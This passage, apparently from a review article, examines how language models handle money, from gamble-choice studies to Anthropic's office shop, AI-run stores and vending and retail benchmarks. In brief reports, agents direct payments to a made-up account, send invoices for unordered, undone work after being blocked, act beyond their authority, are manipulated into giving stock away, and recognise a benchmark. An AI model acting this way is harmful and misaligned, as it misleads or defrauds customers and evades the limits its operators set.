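The better versions were all trained in mathematical reasoning, which Ge and colleagues suggest is the key factor in these differences. Size can't explain them. Larger models tended to be closer to expected value than smaller ones of the same type, but training could outweigh size. For example, Qwen3-30B Thinking came closer to expected value than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a leading commercial model.

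This explanation is plausible, but the pairs don't prove it. The reasoning versions also write more before answering, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of ability from the effect of this habit. Olmo 3's training history suggests that the habit matters. Its developers publish intermediate versions, and the conversational 7B model started out as an early version of the reasoning model. That early version already chose almost perfectly when the gambles were described, and further training for conversation made the choices less reliable. The model could probably still multiply 0.8 by 5,000, so it may have stopped doing the calculation before answering.

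The larger problem is that the 324 questions cover only three pairs of gambles. Suppose a chooser's utility is the payoff raised to some power, where a power of 1 means indifference to risk.

- In the first row, option A is better if 0.33 × 100^r is greater than 0.34 × 96^r, which is true when r is above 0.73.
- In the second row, A is better when r is above 0.63.
- In the third row, B is better when r is below 1.24.

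Anyone with a power between 0.74 and 1.23 therefore makes the same choices as someone who cares only about expected value. Neither a correlation of 1 nor the fitted theory can distinguish a slightly risk-averse model from a slightly risk-seeking one. Under the fitted theory, GPT-5.1 is mildly risk averse and Olmo 3 Think is risk seeking, but both sets of fitted numbers imply the same three choices. Three gambles also don't show how the models would handle ten possible outcomes or a small chance of ruin.

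*Rationality Check!* is a partial counterexample. Across 17 cognitive tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 averaged 0.77 and GPT-4o 0.68, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.75 and the conversational DeepSeek-V3 0.79. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reasoning models sometimes overthink. In their results, however, most of DeepSeek-R1's deficit comes from two tests, one on regret and one in which the model rates how much it likes rational thinking. Without those tests, the two DeepSeek models' averages differ by only 0.01. The advantage of o1 came largely from logic puzzles, and none of the 17 tests is mainly about money.

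### Reasoning before a single answer

The best way to isolate the effect of reasoning is to keep the model the same and change only how much it writes before it answers. In an early version of this test, in STEER, Raman and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to explain its reasoning. Its score on avoiding the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure gains, rose from 0.08 to 0.51, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a similar test with losses, its score rose from 0.39 to 0.87. All the models improved overall, and they improved most on the easier questions and on biases involving risk.

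*Sparks of Rationality* compared Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with their reasoning mode switched on and off. Tak and colleagues also compared the reasoning and conversational versions of Olmo 3 7B. They tested whether the models' choices satisfied four axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone who satisfies all four chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

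| Axiom | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The model chooses between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then again with the options swapped. It should give the same answer. |
| Transitivity | The model compares three options in pairs. Its answers should not form a cycle. |
| Continuity | The model chooses between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rises from 0% to 100%. It should switch once. |
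| Independence | The model compares two options, then compares them again after both get the same chance of a third outcome. Its preference should not change. |

Models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned, in every model family where the comparison was possible. The prompts for the continuity and independence tests told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so those two tests partly measure whether it can calculate.

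In a second experiment, models chose between a sure amount and a gamble whose expected value was 5% to 15% higher or lower, across many combinations of stakes and probabilities. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble was worth more. Without reasoning, models often took the gamble at about the same rate whether it was worth more or less than the sure amount. In a related test with losses, some of these models appeared to favor a bet more when the possible loss was larger.

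These gambles were much more varied than the ones in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, but the two sets of results agree. Tak and colleagues also call it "fundamentally ungrounded" to use models without reasoning in economic settings. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, answered budget questions almost perfectly.

Asking a conversational model to explain its choice differs from training it to reason, and has had mixed effects. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, it made three of four small models favour the first option more. Ge and colleagues found that asking for one sentence of explanation brought most models closer to expected value, while asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. Their prompts asked for the letter of an option "plus" an explanation, so a conversational model may well have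 written its choice first, in which case the explanation couldn't have improved it.

Longer reasoning can also lead a model away from an easy answer. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B wrote several paragraphs about whether to answer "Indifferent", since an AI cannot receive money, before it chose $30. It did answer "Indifferent" when the choice was between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, after pointing out that the two would be equal at an interest rate of 5% a day, which it called unrealistic.

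Reasoning did not remove several of the oddities described earlier. Models still set lower prices when selling than when buying. Qwen3-4B still avoided unknown odds and required less compensation for longer delays. The larger Qwen3-8B required more for longer delays, so size may have helped with this error even though reasoning had not. Reasoning also made models easier to steer. When the prompt told Qwen3-4B to pretend to be afraid, it turned down almost every gamble, including very good ones. In its written reasoning, it treated the fear as an instruction and looked for the choice a frightened person would make.

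### Which results still apply?

Most of these models are out of date. The models in STEER were all from 2023 or earlier, and the newest in STEER-ME was o1-preview, from 2024. The most recent commercial model in any of the six studies is GPT-5.1, and OpenAI has since released several successors. *Sparks of Rationality* also used only small models when it compared results with reasoning turned on and off.

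Of the failures seen in older models, calculation errors are the least likely to remain in newer ones. When a question states the goal, the payoffs and the probabilities, choosing well is mostly arithmetic, and models have become much better at arithmetic both through training to reason and through reasoning before they answer. Newer models also bid almost perfectly in Zhu and colleagues' auctions when the auction is described in the standard way.

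There is less reason to expect progress where a model has to work out which problem it faces, or to value something that has no correct price. Recent models still often made choices between gambles that contradicted the prices they put on those gambles. Claude Sonnet 5's mistake with the reworded auction rules was much like GPT-4o's in STEER-ME, because each model solved a more familiar problem than the one it was given.

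## What happened when models managed real money?

Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's office in 2025 and lost money. The job required very little arithmetic, since the model had to sell things for more than they cost.

Anthropic gave the model a web search tool, control of the self-checkout prices, and access to Slack, a workplace chat program, where it talked to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs charged by the hour for restocking and, without the model's knowledge, also acted as the wholesaler from which it ordered stock by email. Anthropic left the starting balance out of the prompt it published and showed the loss only as a falling line on a chart. The line drops most steeply where the model bought many metal cubes, which it later sold at a loss.

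### Easy sums, bad decisions

Several of the shop's decisions would have been trivial as questions in a choice experiment.

| What happened in the shop | The same decision as a test question | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| A customer offered $100 for drinks that cost $15 online | Would you like to make $85, less shipping? | Promised to keep the request in mind |
| Staff wanted tungsten cubes | Should the price be above or below the cost? | Quoted prices without looking up the cost |
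| Almost every customer qualified for a 25% staff discount | Should you cut nearly all your prices by a quarter? | Announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days |
| A staff fridge beside the shop held free Coke Zero | Will people pay $3 for something they can have for nothing? | Kept charging $3 |

Nobody asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 these questions, but it would very likely have answered them correctly. A test question gives the model the choice and the figures it needs. The drinks offer, by contrast, arrived as a chat message, and the agent had to recognise it as an opportunity and search for the cost before it could calculate the profit. It priced the cubes without looking up what they cost.

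The discount is harder to excuse because an employee gave the agent the fact it was missing, that "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". The agent replied that this was an excellent point. A 25% discount removes all the profit on anything with a markup of a third or less. For example, a snack bought for $3 and priced at $4 sells for $3 after the discount.

The agent did some things well. It quickly found two sellers of Dutch products when a customer asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it started a pre-order service when an employee suggested one. It turned down orders for sensitive items and refused to explain how to make harmful substances. But it raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. For a while it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

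Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on missing tools and loose prompts, which it expected to be able to fix.

### Newer models, better tools and a supervisor

The second phase tested that expectation, but it changed several things together, so it could not show which fix worked. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced the old model. The inventory system always showed what each item had cost. The agent also got a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. New prompts made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. The business also expanded to New York and London and added a second machine in San Francisco.

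By December 2025, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. Anthropic again published charts of the results without a total, and acknowledged that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. They led the agent to quote higher prices and longer delivery times, but more realistic ones. It is plausible that the checks helped, because an agent that can see the cost of a cube is in a situation much closer to a choice experiment. But nobody ran the old model with the new tools or the new model with the old ones, so the effects of the tools and the model can't be separated. Two other changes had little to do with the agent's judgement. The staff had begun to tire of pressing it for discounts, and Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine that made it easier to sell some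 of the tungsten cubes at a profit.

The supervisor was a second agent, which Anthropic named Seymour Cash and made CEO. It set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The CEO approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Because a refund gives up the whole price and a discount only part of it, extra refunds can outweigh the savings from fewer discounts. For example, a shop that stops giving eighty discounts of $1 but gives twenty extra refunds of $5 ends up $20 worse off. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable in spite of its CEO.

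The two agents ran on the same underlying model, so the supervisor tended to miss what the shopkeeper missed. The supervisor also made its own mistakes. One of its messages reported $2,649.20 in sales toward a $15,000 target and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. On some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic changed their prompts. A third agent, which designed and sold T-shirts and other branded goods, did better, and many of its products made a decent profit.

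Neither the shopkeeper nor the CEO rejected an engineer's proposal to fix a price now for a large quantity of onions in January. The CEO drafted a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the middle of one supplier's current price range. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference between the contract price and the January price. At a January price of $0.80, the shop would owe 400 × $0.15 = $60, and at $0.50 it would receive $60. The shop would have been betting on the price of onions without charging for the risk, against a customer with little reason to sign unless he or she expected the price to rise. In another message, the CEO had banned any pricing below a 50% margin. The agents dropped the plan only when another employee told them that a 1958 US law prohibits trading in onion futures.

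Other failures came from the agent believing whatever people wrote. After an employee reported shoplifting, the agent tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone. Another employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a large group had voted on a name for the CEO, and the agent then announced that a member of staff had been elected CEO.

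Anthropic also invited reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* to try to break the system in their own newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), that machine went bankrupt after the reporters manipulated the agent into "giving away its entire inventory for free". Because the reporters were trying to break the system, the result is a fair test of its security but a poor guide to how the shop would do with ordinary customers.

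### Shops open to the public

Andon Labs then opened businesses that mostly served people outside its partner companies. Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, started in April 2026 with a $100,000 budget, a three-year lease and a company credit card, according to NDTV's *Andon Market*. An agent called Luna chooses the products and sets the prices. Early on, it ordered too many candles, according to the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the relevant policy but had to be reminded of it. In September, Slashdot summarized a reporter's visit under a headline that described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

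The café in Stockholm, which runs on Google's Gemini, opened in the same month. Its ordering mistakes show how many practical details the list of options in a choice experiment leaves out. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that the agent bought 120 eggs in its first week of ordering, although the café had no stove. When the baristas told the agent they couldn't cook the eggs, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly. Canned tomatoes do reduce waste, so this choice would count as correct in an experiment that measured only waste.

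The café also shows how early results can mislead. In mid-May, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) looked back at the first two weeks. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), at about the same time the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. These figures don't show whether the café was running at a profit or a loss, since some of the spending would have gone on things that a new café buys only once. As described earlier, Tuutti later found that it still wasn't making a profit.

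### Starting a business in three days

Two experiments gave agents money and left them to invent a business. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and a bank account, and were told to make as much money as they could. The experiment was meant to last 72 hours, but the organisers stopped at least two agents early because the agents were bothering strangers. The combined balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20. The only revenue was $5 that xAI's Grok 4.5 had paid itself. Running the models cost about $2,800, nearly eight times as much as the models spent on their businesses.

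Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 tried to sell reviews of public software projects by emailing the owners a free report and offering a paid one. When its email services began to block it, it sent the owners invoices through the payment company Stripe, because Stripe would deliver them. The invoices totaled $12,350 for work that the owners had not ordered and the agent had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all of them. The agent treated its blocked emails as a delivery problem, although it had no evidence that anyone wanted to pay.

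Most of the seven agents spent more than half their time waiting. Meta's Muse waited for more than 40 hours without a break. Waiting can be a reasonable choice for an agent with no promising idea, because it costs less than buying advertisements.

The same problem affects the ranking of the 15 loss-making online businesses described earlier, which Andon Labs launched on November 30, 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. The businesses had to deliver within 24 hours, refund customers easily and avoid contacting strangers uninvited. These are the results for each model's five businesses, from the list that Andon Labs published and the revenue figures that Faisal reports:

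| | Sales | Revenue | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

An owner who left the money in the bank would have done better than all 15. Astra reached roughly that conclusion but still spent $65 per business on advertising. It also interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers.

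Fable came second. Its revenue and losses add up to about $1,710 in spending, so it earned 41 cents for every dollar it spent. All of its sales came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something. Faisal puts the typical rate for businesses run by humans at about 4%. At that rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640. If the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil, the five businesses would then have lost about $70 in total instead of $1,013. But the 4% presumably includes established shops with reviews and returning customers, which a three-day-old business doesn't have, so a competent person working under the same rules might well have lost money too.

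The ranking is also uncertain. One business, which sold funeral programmes, accounted for half of Fable's total loss, and Astra's worst business lost more money than four of Fable's five businesses did. With so few businesses per model, the gap between Astra and Fable could easily be luck, though luck is a less likely explanation for the gap between Astra and Neon.

### What a single run can establish

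A single tungsten cube sold below cost is enough to show that a model able to subtract may still sell at a loss. Field deployments are useful mainly because they uncover failures that nobody would have thought to test for, such as using invoices as advertising or betting on onions.

These accounts are much weaker evidence of how often such failures happen, because measuring that requires also counting the decisions that went well. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the shop agent's name, mentions dozens of decisions a day. At 30 a day, the agent would have made about 4,500 in its first five months, and the press has covered only a handful of them. Strange decisions also get more attention than sensible ones. The Stockholm baristas, for example, put the agent's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

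It is also not always clear which decisions the agent made. According to the same post, Luna turns to a human "Board" when a tool breaks or a strategic question comes up. A reader had asked for logs separating human decisions from the agent's, and the post gives an example from that week in response. In the second phase of Project Vend, a human had to approve every purchase, and Anthropic writes that the agents needed a great deal of human support, partly to get them out of trouble with customers.

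The early results were probably worse than they would have been elsewhere, because the customers were Anthropic staff who knew they were dealing with a language model and immediately tried to make it misbehave. Few ordinary customers would bother to do that. But the staff were doing it for fun, and a professional fraudster would have more to gain from the same weaknesses and would not lose interest after a few months.

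The causes of the models' behavior are the hardest thing to establish. Around April 1, 2025, the first shopkeeper described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic published a detailed account of the episode but says it doesn't understand what triggered it. Anthropic's explanation for the discounts, described earlier, is untested.

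Both companies also have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells the models and Andon Labs has a platform for running companies with them. But they have published many embarrassing failures, so there is little reason to think they invented or hid the main results. The more serious problem, as with the café, is that nobody ran the same shop with a different manager.

### A market with a control group

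Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the exception, because it compared two models at the same task. In December 2025, 69 employees each received $100 for an agent to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then the agents traded with each other on Slack for a week without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the goods included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

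Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Because the assignment was random, a consistent difference in results must come from the model rather than from the person's belongings or instructions.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate |
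|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | about 2 more |
| Chance of selling an item | 7 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less |

These differences are substantial, given that the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same seller and buyer both times. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 because several agents wanted it, while Haiku asked $40 and got $35.

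Anthropic also reports that Opus agents sold items for an average of $24.18 to Haiku agents and $18.63 to other Opus agents. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that a weaker buyer loses on the same item, so part of it probably comes from differences in what was sold.

The experiment has two larger limitations. First, only one of the four runs led to an exchange of real goods, and everyone in that run had Opus. The comparison between models therefore rests on deals that nobody carried out, although the participants did not know which run was real when they rated the results. Second, there was no run in which people bargained for themselves. Opus got better prices than Haiku, but a better price for the buyer is a worse price for the seller. One agent bought its owner a snowboard that he already had, and we cannot tell from the prices whether the agents generally matched goods with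 the people who wanted them most.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explains nearly all of the gap.

The participants barely noticed which model had represented them. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the overall result of the Opus run and 11 that of the Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance. An owner's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an agent has managed money well.

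## How do models compare with simple rules in simulated businesses?

In a simulation, researchers can have different managers run the same shop several times each, which they can't do with a real business like the Stockholm café. Repeated runs help them tell a bad strategy from bad luck. They also know how the simulated customers decide, so they can calculate what a different price would have earned. Most usefully, they can have a short program run the shop by a textbook rule and compare its earnings with the agent's. If the program earns more, an owner has little reason to pay for the agent.

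### Staying in business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day. The agent looked up real wholesalers and emailed them orders, and GPT-4o wrote their replies. GPT-4o also set each product's usual price, how many people bought it at that price and how strongly they reacted to price changes. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and the score was net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price.

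Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the task, for five hours, ended with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. The agent had tried to stock the machine on the morning of a delivery date, before the goods had arrived, then concluded that the business had failed and declared it closed. When it kept being charged the $2 fee, it reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, and most of the other models' collapses began with the same kind of mistake.

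Sonnet's average also overstates how well it usually did, since only one of its five runs ended with more cash than it started with. In its highest-scoring run, Sonnet kept ordering new products when the machine ran low instead of restocking from storage.

The length of the text does not seem to explain these collapses. An agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so if growing text confused the models, the trouble should start before that window was full. Sonnet made its last sale on day 102 on average, 51 days after its window filled. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, long before its window filled on day 111. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one.

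These results suggest that growing text isn't the only cause of the failures, but they don't rule out forgetting. Once the context window is full, every new message pushes out an old one, so an agent that fails on day 102 may have lost something it learned on day 20. But forgetting can't explain why some models stopped selling before the window was full.

Anthropic opened its office shop partly to see how such results would carry over to the physical world. The lessons from real machines then went into Vending-Bench 2, in which suppliers overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The run always covers a full year unless the agent goes bankrupt, and unsold stock no longer counts. These are some of the average balances that Andon Labs had published by late September 2026, including three from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*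 (2026):

| Model | Balance after one year (rounded) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The balance does not include the cost of running the model. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees cuts Astra's lead by about two-thirds.

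The best agents now keep working at a steady rate for the whole year, so how well they run the business has become a more interesting question than whether they can stay in business. We can't really judge that from Vending-Bench 2, because the $63,000 mentioned earlier is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong strategy could earn, not the result of a run.

### Twenty machines and a textbook rule

AutoVend, which Shi and colleagues published in October 2026, does include a simple rule that runs under the same conditions as the models. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and has 180 days. Its 20 machines are in places such as factories, universities, apartment blocks, hotels and offices. The prompt explains the costs and describes in words how demand works, but suggests no strategy. All five models ran at their highest reasoning setting.

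The rule-based baseline is ordinary software that uses only information the agents could also look up. It works like this:

1. Estimate the demand for each product, and how much it varies, from the last 30 days.
2. Set a target stock that balances the cost of running out against the cost of having too much.
3. Once a week, fill the machines back up to their targets.
4. Order enough to cover the delivery time, after subtracting the stock on hand and the goods already on their way.
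5. Choose products by how well they have sold.
6. Try slightly different prices and keep the ones that bring in more gross profit.

The second step uses a formula from the 1950s called the newsvendor rule. Suppose a snack costs 2 yuan and sells for 4.50, so each missed sale loses 2.50 in profit. Each unsold snack costs 0.50 in storage and spoilage. The best target is the stock level that covers demand with a probability of 2.50 / (2.50 + 0.50), or 83%. If weekly demand averages 20 with a standard deviation of 6, the target is about 26, so a machine with 9 left gets 17 more.

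| | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Quality of product mix | Stock wasted | Pricing regret (yuan) | Shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.99 | 0.60% | 30.18 | 89% |
| Rule-based baseline | 211 | 1.03 | 0.17% | 4.32 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.82 | 0.27% | 2.45 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 0.62 | 1.85% | 4.22 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.50 | 0.16% | 1.32 | 32% |
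| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.66 | 0.60% | 3.29 | 42% |

(The quality of the product mix is its expected gross profit relative to a reference mix. Pricing regret is the gross profit per machine per day that an agent gives up by not charging the best prices for the stock on its shelves.)

All three GPT-6.1 Sol runs beat the rule and none of the other models' 12 runs did, so a few unlucky runs can't explain those models' low averages. GPT-6.1 Sol's gain over the rule also exceeded its price. By the paper's figures, it cost about $240 (less than 2,000 yuan) per run and ended with 98,000 yuan more than the rule.

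### Why good decisions did not add up

Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock and had the lowest pricing regret, but it ended with less than half as much as the rule. Its machines were completely empty a quarter of the time, even though it had suitable products in the warehouse. Putting few goods on the shelves leaves less to waste and less to misprice, because pricing regret covers only the stock on the shelf. Neither measure includes the sales that an empty machine misses. The rule wasted almost exactly as little stock while keeping its shelves twice as full.

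Good decisions in one area also can't make up for bad ones elsewhere, because their effects multiply. Suppose a machine that always had the right products in stock would earn 100 yuan a day. An agent that picks products with half that potential and leaves the machine empty a quarter of the time earns 100 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.50 yuan, even with perfect prices. These are roughly Sonnet's figures, and its assets grew by 37% as much as the rule's. The match is partly luck, since storage and visits also cost money, but the example shows how an agent can do one part of the job better than all the others and still finish near the bottom.

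GPT-6.1 Sol, by contrast, gave up about 30 yuan per machine per day through its prices, far more than any other model. Its assets still grew by 75 yuan per machine per day, compared with 47 for the rule and 18 for Sonnet.

AutoVend's demand formula suggests how the top earner could do so badly on price. Leaving aside random shocks, a machine's expected daily sales are

U × W / (U + W)

where W is the combined appeal of everything on the shelf. It falls when prices rise. U is a fixed number for each machine, and sales can approach it but never exceed it. When W is much larger than U, sales are already close to the ceiling, and raising prices hardly reduces them.

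Shi and colleagues assume that a 1% higher price lowers a product's appeal by between 2.4% and 3.5%. If the drop is 3%, doubling every price would cut sales by 69% at a machine stocked like a typical one in the real company's records, but by only 17% at one filled with the most appealing products. Doubling the price of a drink that costs 5 yuan and normally sells for 8 would also raise the profit on it from 3 yuan to 11. An agent that kept its machines full of popular products at ordinary prices would therefore sell a lot and still have a very high pricing regret. GPT-6.1 Sol may have done this. Its prices might have been sensible in a real hotel, where guests may react differently.

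DeepSeek V4.1 Flash almost never let a machine run empty, but it stocked less profitable products and spent too much on delivering them. In one run, a campus machine earned 5.14 yuan in gross profit between two visits on consecutive days. The second visit cost 35 yuan and added four items.

Kimi K3 bought too much of the wrong things. In one run, it ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169. Some needed restocking, but others had not sold at all in that period. It ordered another 80 units of one product that had not sold, when the warehouse already held 2,158. In another run, it tried to restock seven machines on day 170, and all 49 of its instructions were rejected. It had checked that the warehouse held 4,701 items, but not whether they were the products it was trying to stock.

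The agents had half a year to learn from such mistakes, and several reduced their waste or improved their prices. But in 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly in days 136 to 165 than in days 16 to 45. DeepSeek's gross profit rose, for example, but higher spending on storage and visits used up most of the gain. The weather and holidays differed between the two periods, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents' decisions got worse.

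### A supermarket and four online stores

Two other simulations also show agents doing parts of the job well without much effect on the overall result. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket using a real chain's sales records. The store has 96 products with five suppliers each, a budget of 30,000 and a daily rent of 600. The paper tests seven models and reports only the best run of each.

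Four of the seven shops closed between day 58 and day 73. A shop that never ordered anything would run out of money on day 50 and close about ten days later, so these four agents did little better than doing nothing. Only two shops lasted the full 180 days. GPT-5.5 finished with the most, 24,351, but this was less than it started with, whereas a fixed rule reached 131,510.

Before 97% of its orders and price changes, GPT-5.5 had looked up all the types of information that Zhang and colleagues consider necessary, but its prices were still 18% away, on average, from the level that past sales suggested was most profitable. Across all models, agents picked the cheapest supplier for 56% of the products they ordered and the best one for only 22%. Agents can see the saving from a cheaper supplier immediately, but the returns and bad reviews come later.

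*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 100,000 yuan each and a year to run up to four online stores. The models had to negotiate with suppliers, about a quarter of whom were fraudulent.

| | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Spending that went to fraudulent suppliers | Share of the possible discount won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431 | 18.5% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 702 | 16.6% | 0.70 |
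| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259 | 0.1% | 0.81 |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of the 18 models at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, but it ranked in the middle overall. Agents could afford to be cheated, because most fraudulent suppliers either charged a price that an honest one might also have charged or delivered most of the goods. Spending too fast was more dangerous. Two of GPT-5.5's five runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any customer's money had reached the account. On more than a third of the days when an agent's bank account was overdrawn, its sales account held enough money to cover the gap, but the agent had not transferred it.

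Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 came first among the open models. Their leaderboard also contains only language models. GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its money by 14, but without a simple rule to compare it with, we can't tell whether that is impressive or whether the simulated market is easy to make money in.

### Are the rules fair opponents?

The supermarket rule has a large advantage. It uses each supplier's exact quality score and the exact effect of every news story on demand or costs, while the agents have to infer quality from returns and reviews. Zhang and colleagues also tried several settings for the rule and reported the one that did best, whereas an agent has to learn as it goes. They call the rule a privileged reference and don't present it as a direct competitor. The fivefold gap between it and GPT-5.5 therefore reflects both poor management and missing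 information. Running the rule on only the information agents can see would separate the two effects.

Their comparison of prices is also nearly circular. The rule sets each price at the one that earned the highest profit in past sales, and the researchers then measure how far all prices, including the rule's, are from much the same number. This explains why the rule misses by only 2%.

AutoVend's rule is a much fairer baseline. It uses no hidden information, its method has been in textbooks for decades, and the agents could query their sales records to calculate the same averages. The rule still has a subtle advantage, because the same people wrote it and built the simulation, where a product's basic appeal at each machine never changes. Averaging the last 30 days works well when tastes are stable. If a new café opened next door or a snack went out of fashion, an agent that understood the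 reason might adapt faster, but nobody has tested this in AutoVend.

Neither rule had to talk to anyone. AutoVend has no haggling suppliers or angry customers, and the supermarket simulation leaves out negotiation too. Vending-Bench 2 and E-Commerce Bench include negotiation, but their leaderboards don't include a rule. The existing comparisons therefore cover counting stock and setting prices, the parts of a business where rules are strongest. The rule, or GPT-6.1 Sol, is probably the right choice for an owner who needs only those tasks done. A rule can't do the whole job for a shop that also has to answer emails. The obvious design there, which none of these studies tried, is an agent that handles the messages and leaves the ordering to a program.

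### How far one simulated world generalizes

AutoVend's results come from three runs per model in a single world with the same random seed. The rule's result varied by only about 1% across three seeds, so the random events probably matter little. But a new seed changes only those events, not the rent, the visit fee or how customers react to prices. A different visit fee alone could change which strategy is best. If a visit cost 5 yuan instead of 35, DeepSeek's repeated visits with four items would be much less expensive.

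Shi and colleagues checked the simulated demand against real sales from 67 machines over eight weeks. Simulated total sales were within 0.7% of the real total, but the simulation was only moderately good at predicting sales for individual machines. Its typical error for a single machine in a single week was 47% of sales, compared with 56% for a forecast that repeats the average of the previous four weeks.

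The rankings of models also change from one simulation to the next, so a good score in one simulated business is a poor guide to which model would do best in another, even another simulated one. In Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.7 earned more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.5 came third with about $7,500. In E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most and Opus 4.7 the least, with less than a fifth as much. One possible reason is that a single vending machine can sell only a limited amount, which makes buying cheaply important, while an agent with four online stores can earn more by expanding. Opus 4.7 was the better bargainer but much less active, taking 432 turns in the year compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 1,367.

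Newer models can also recognize the simulation. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5.2 realized it was in Vending-Bench 2 and recalled from the published paper that every product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a fixed response to price. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and it took customers' complaints for exam questions. These suspicions were reasonable, because the public description of the test mentions both supplier failures and complaints. But the agent bargained weakly, placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and came 12th.

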